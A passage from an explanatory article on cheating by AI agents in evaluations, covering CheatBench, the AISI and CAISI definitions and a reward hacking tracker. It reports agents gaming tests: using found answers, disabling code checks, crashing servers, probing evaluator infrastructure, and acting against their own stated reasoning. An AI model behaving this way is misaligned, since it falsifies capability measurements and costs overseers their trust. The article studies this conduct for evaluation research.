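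The researchers also describe an agent that has to prove a theorem and finds an existing proof in its workspace. Consulting the proof may be helpful if a user just wants a proof, but it would be cheating in a job interview, even though the files and the agent's action can be identical in both cases.

Phan and colleagues usually expect honest work without telling the agent so. They argue that an explicit ban on cheating would test whether the agent follows instructions and would hint that someone is checking. The average cheating score across ten task categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Sycophancy is the one category that measures how far a model's probability estimates shift towards the user's views instead of labelling individual answers as cheating.

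The wording of the assignment can change how an agent behaves, as well as whether its behaviour counts as tampering. A chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues instead asked them to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. The harness can also affect how often an agent cheats. In nine categories, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

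A causal diagram of the geography test would show a path from reading the file through the submitted coordinates to the score. The agent hasn't changed the scoring function, so this isn't reward-function tampering. Whether it is observation tampering depends on the task-relevant feature. If that feature is the photograph's location, the coordinates are correct and nothing is wrong with the input. If it is the agent's skill at reading visual clues, which is the better choice for a tournament, the coordinates no longer show it.

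In at least one run, an agent's judgement agreed with the researchers'. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the model's abilities. After seven rejected attempts, it found a file of a colleague's designs. It reasoned that it shouldn't look at them because using them would misrepresent its abilities, but it opened the file in the next step.

### Working definitions of cheating

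Government evaluators use broader definitions because they want to know whether they can trust their test results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as an action that falls outside a task's scope or breaks its rules, and that pursues a goal through a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

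AISI applied this definition to cybersecurity tests in which models search a simulated environment for a hidden piece of text. A language model read the transcripts and labelled the cheating. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the language model may have missed some attempts. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood what was allowed.

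AISI's labels cover attempts as well as successes. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model tried to access AISI's own evaluation infrastructure and set off a security alert, but did no damage. Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, an agent tampers only if it influences the reward function or its input, so a failed attempt doesn't count. A diagram of what the model changed would leave out this attempt, which any evaluator would want to know about.

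Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is "intended to measure" and how the evaluators implemented it, so that the result is no longer a valid measurement. In at least 0.2% of the transcripts from one coding benchmark, a model succeeded by disabling checks in the code. In at least 4.8% of the transcripts from a cybersecurity benchmark, a model succeeded by crashing a server instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability.

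These differences in definition make cheating rates hard to compare. On Cybench, another set of cybersecurity tasks, CAISI found that models had succeeded by looking up answers in at least 0.3% of all transcripts. *Every Model Cheats* cites a later study that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* itself also counts failed attempts and flags any internet search that names the challenge or the event it came from, even if the model finds no solution.

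The choice of scenarios also matters. Gray Swan, a security startup quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes reward hacking as a habit models can learn when training rewards them for passing a check without doing the task. Its December 2026 tracker measures this habit in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the results, and three of the tracked models also appear in CheatBench.

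| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests show that Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two, but they disagree about which of those cheats more.

Developers can also disagree with a benchmark's label. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test in which Claude found an indirect way to make a change that the rules prohibited. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated the solution. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but added that finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. When Anthropic clarified that the policy was meant to rule out indirect changes too, Claude stopped using the loophole.
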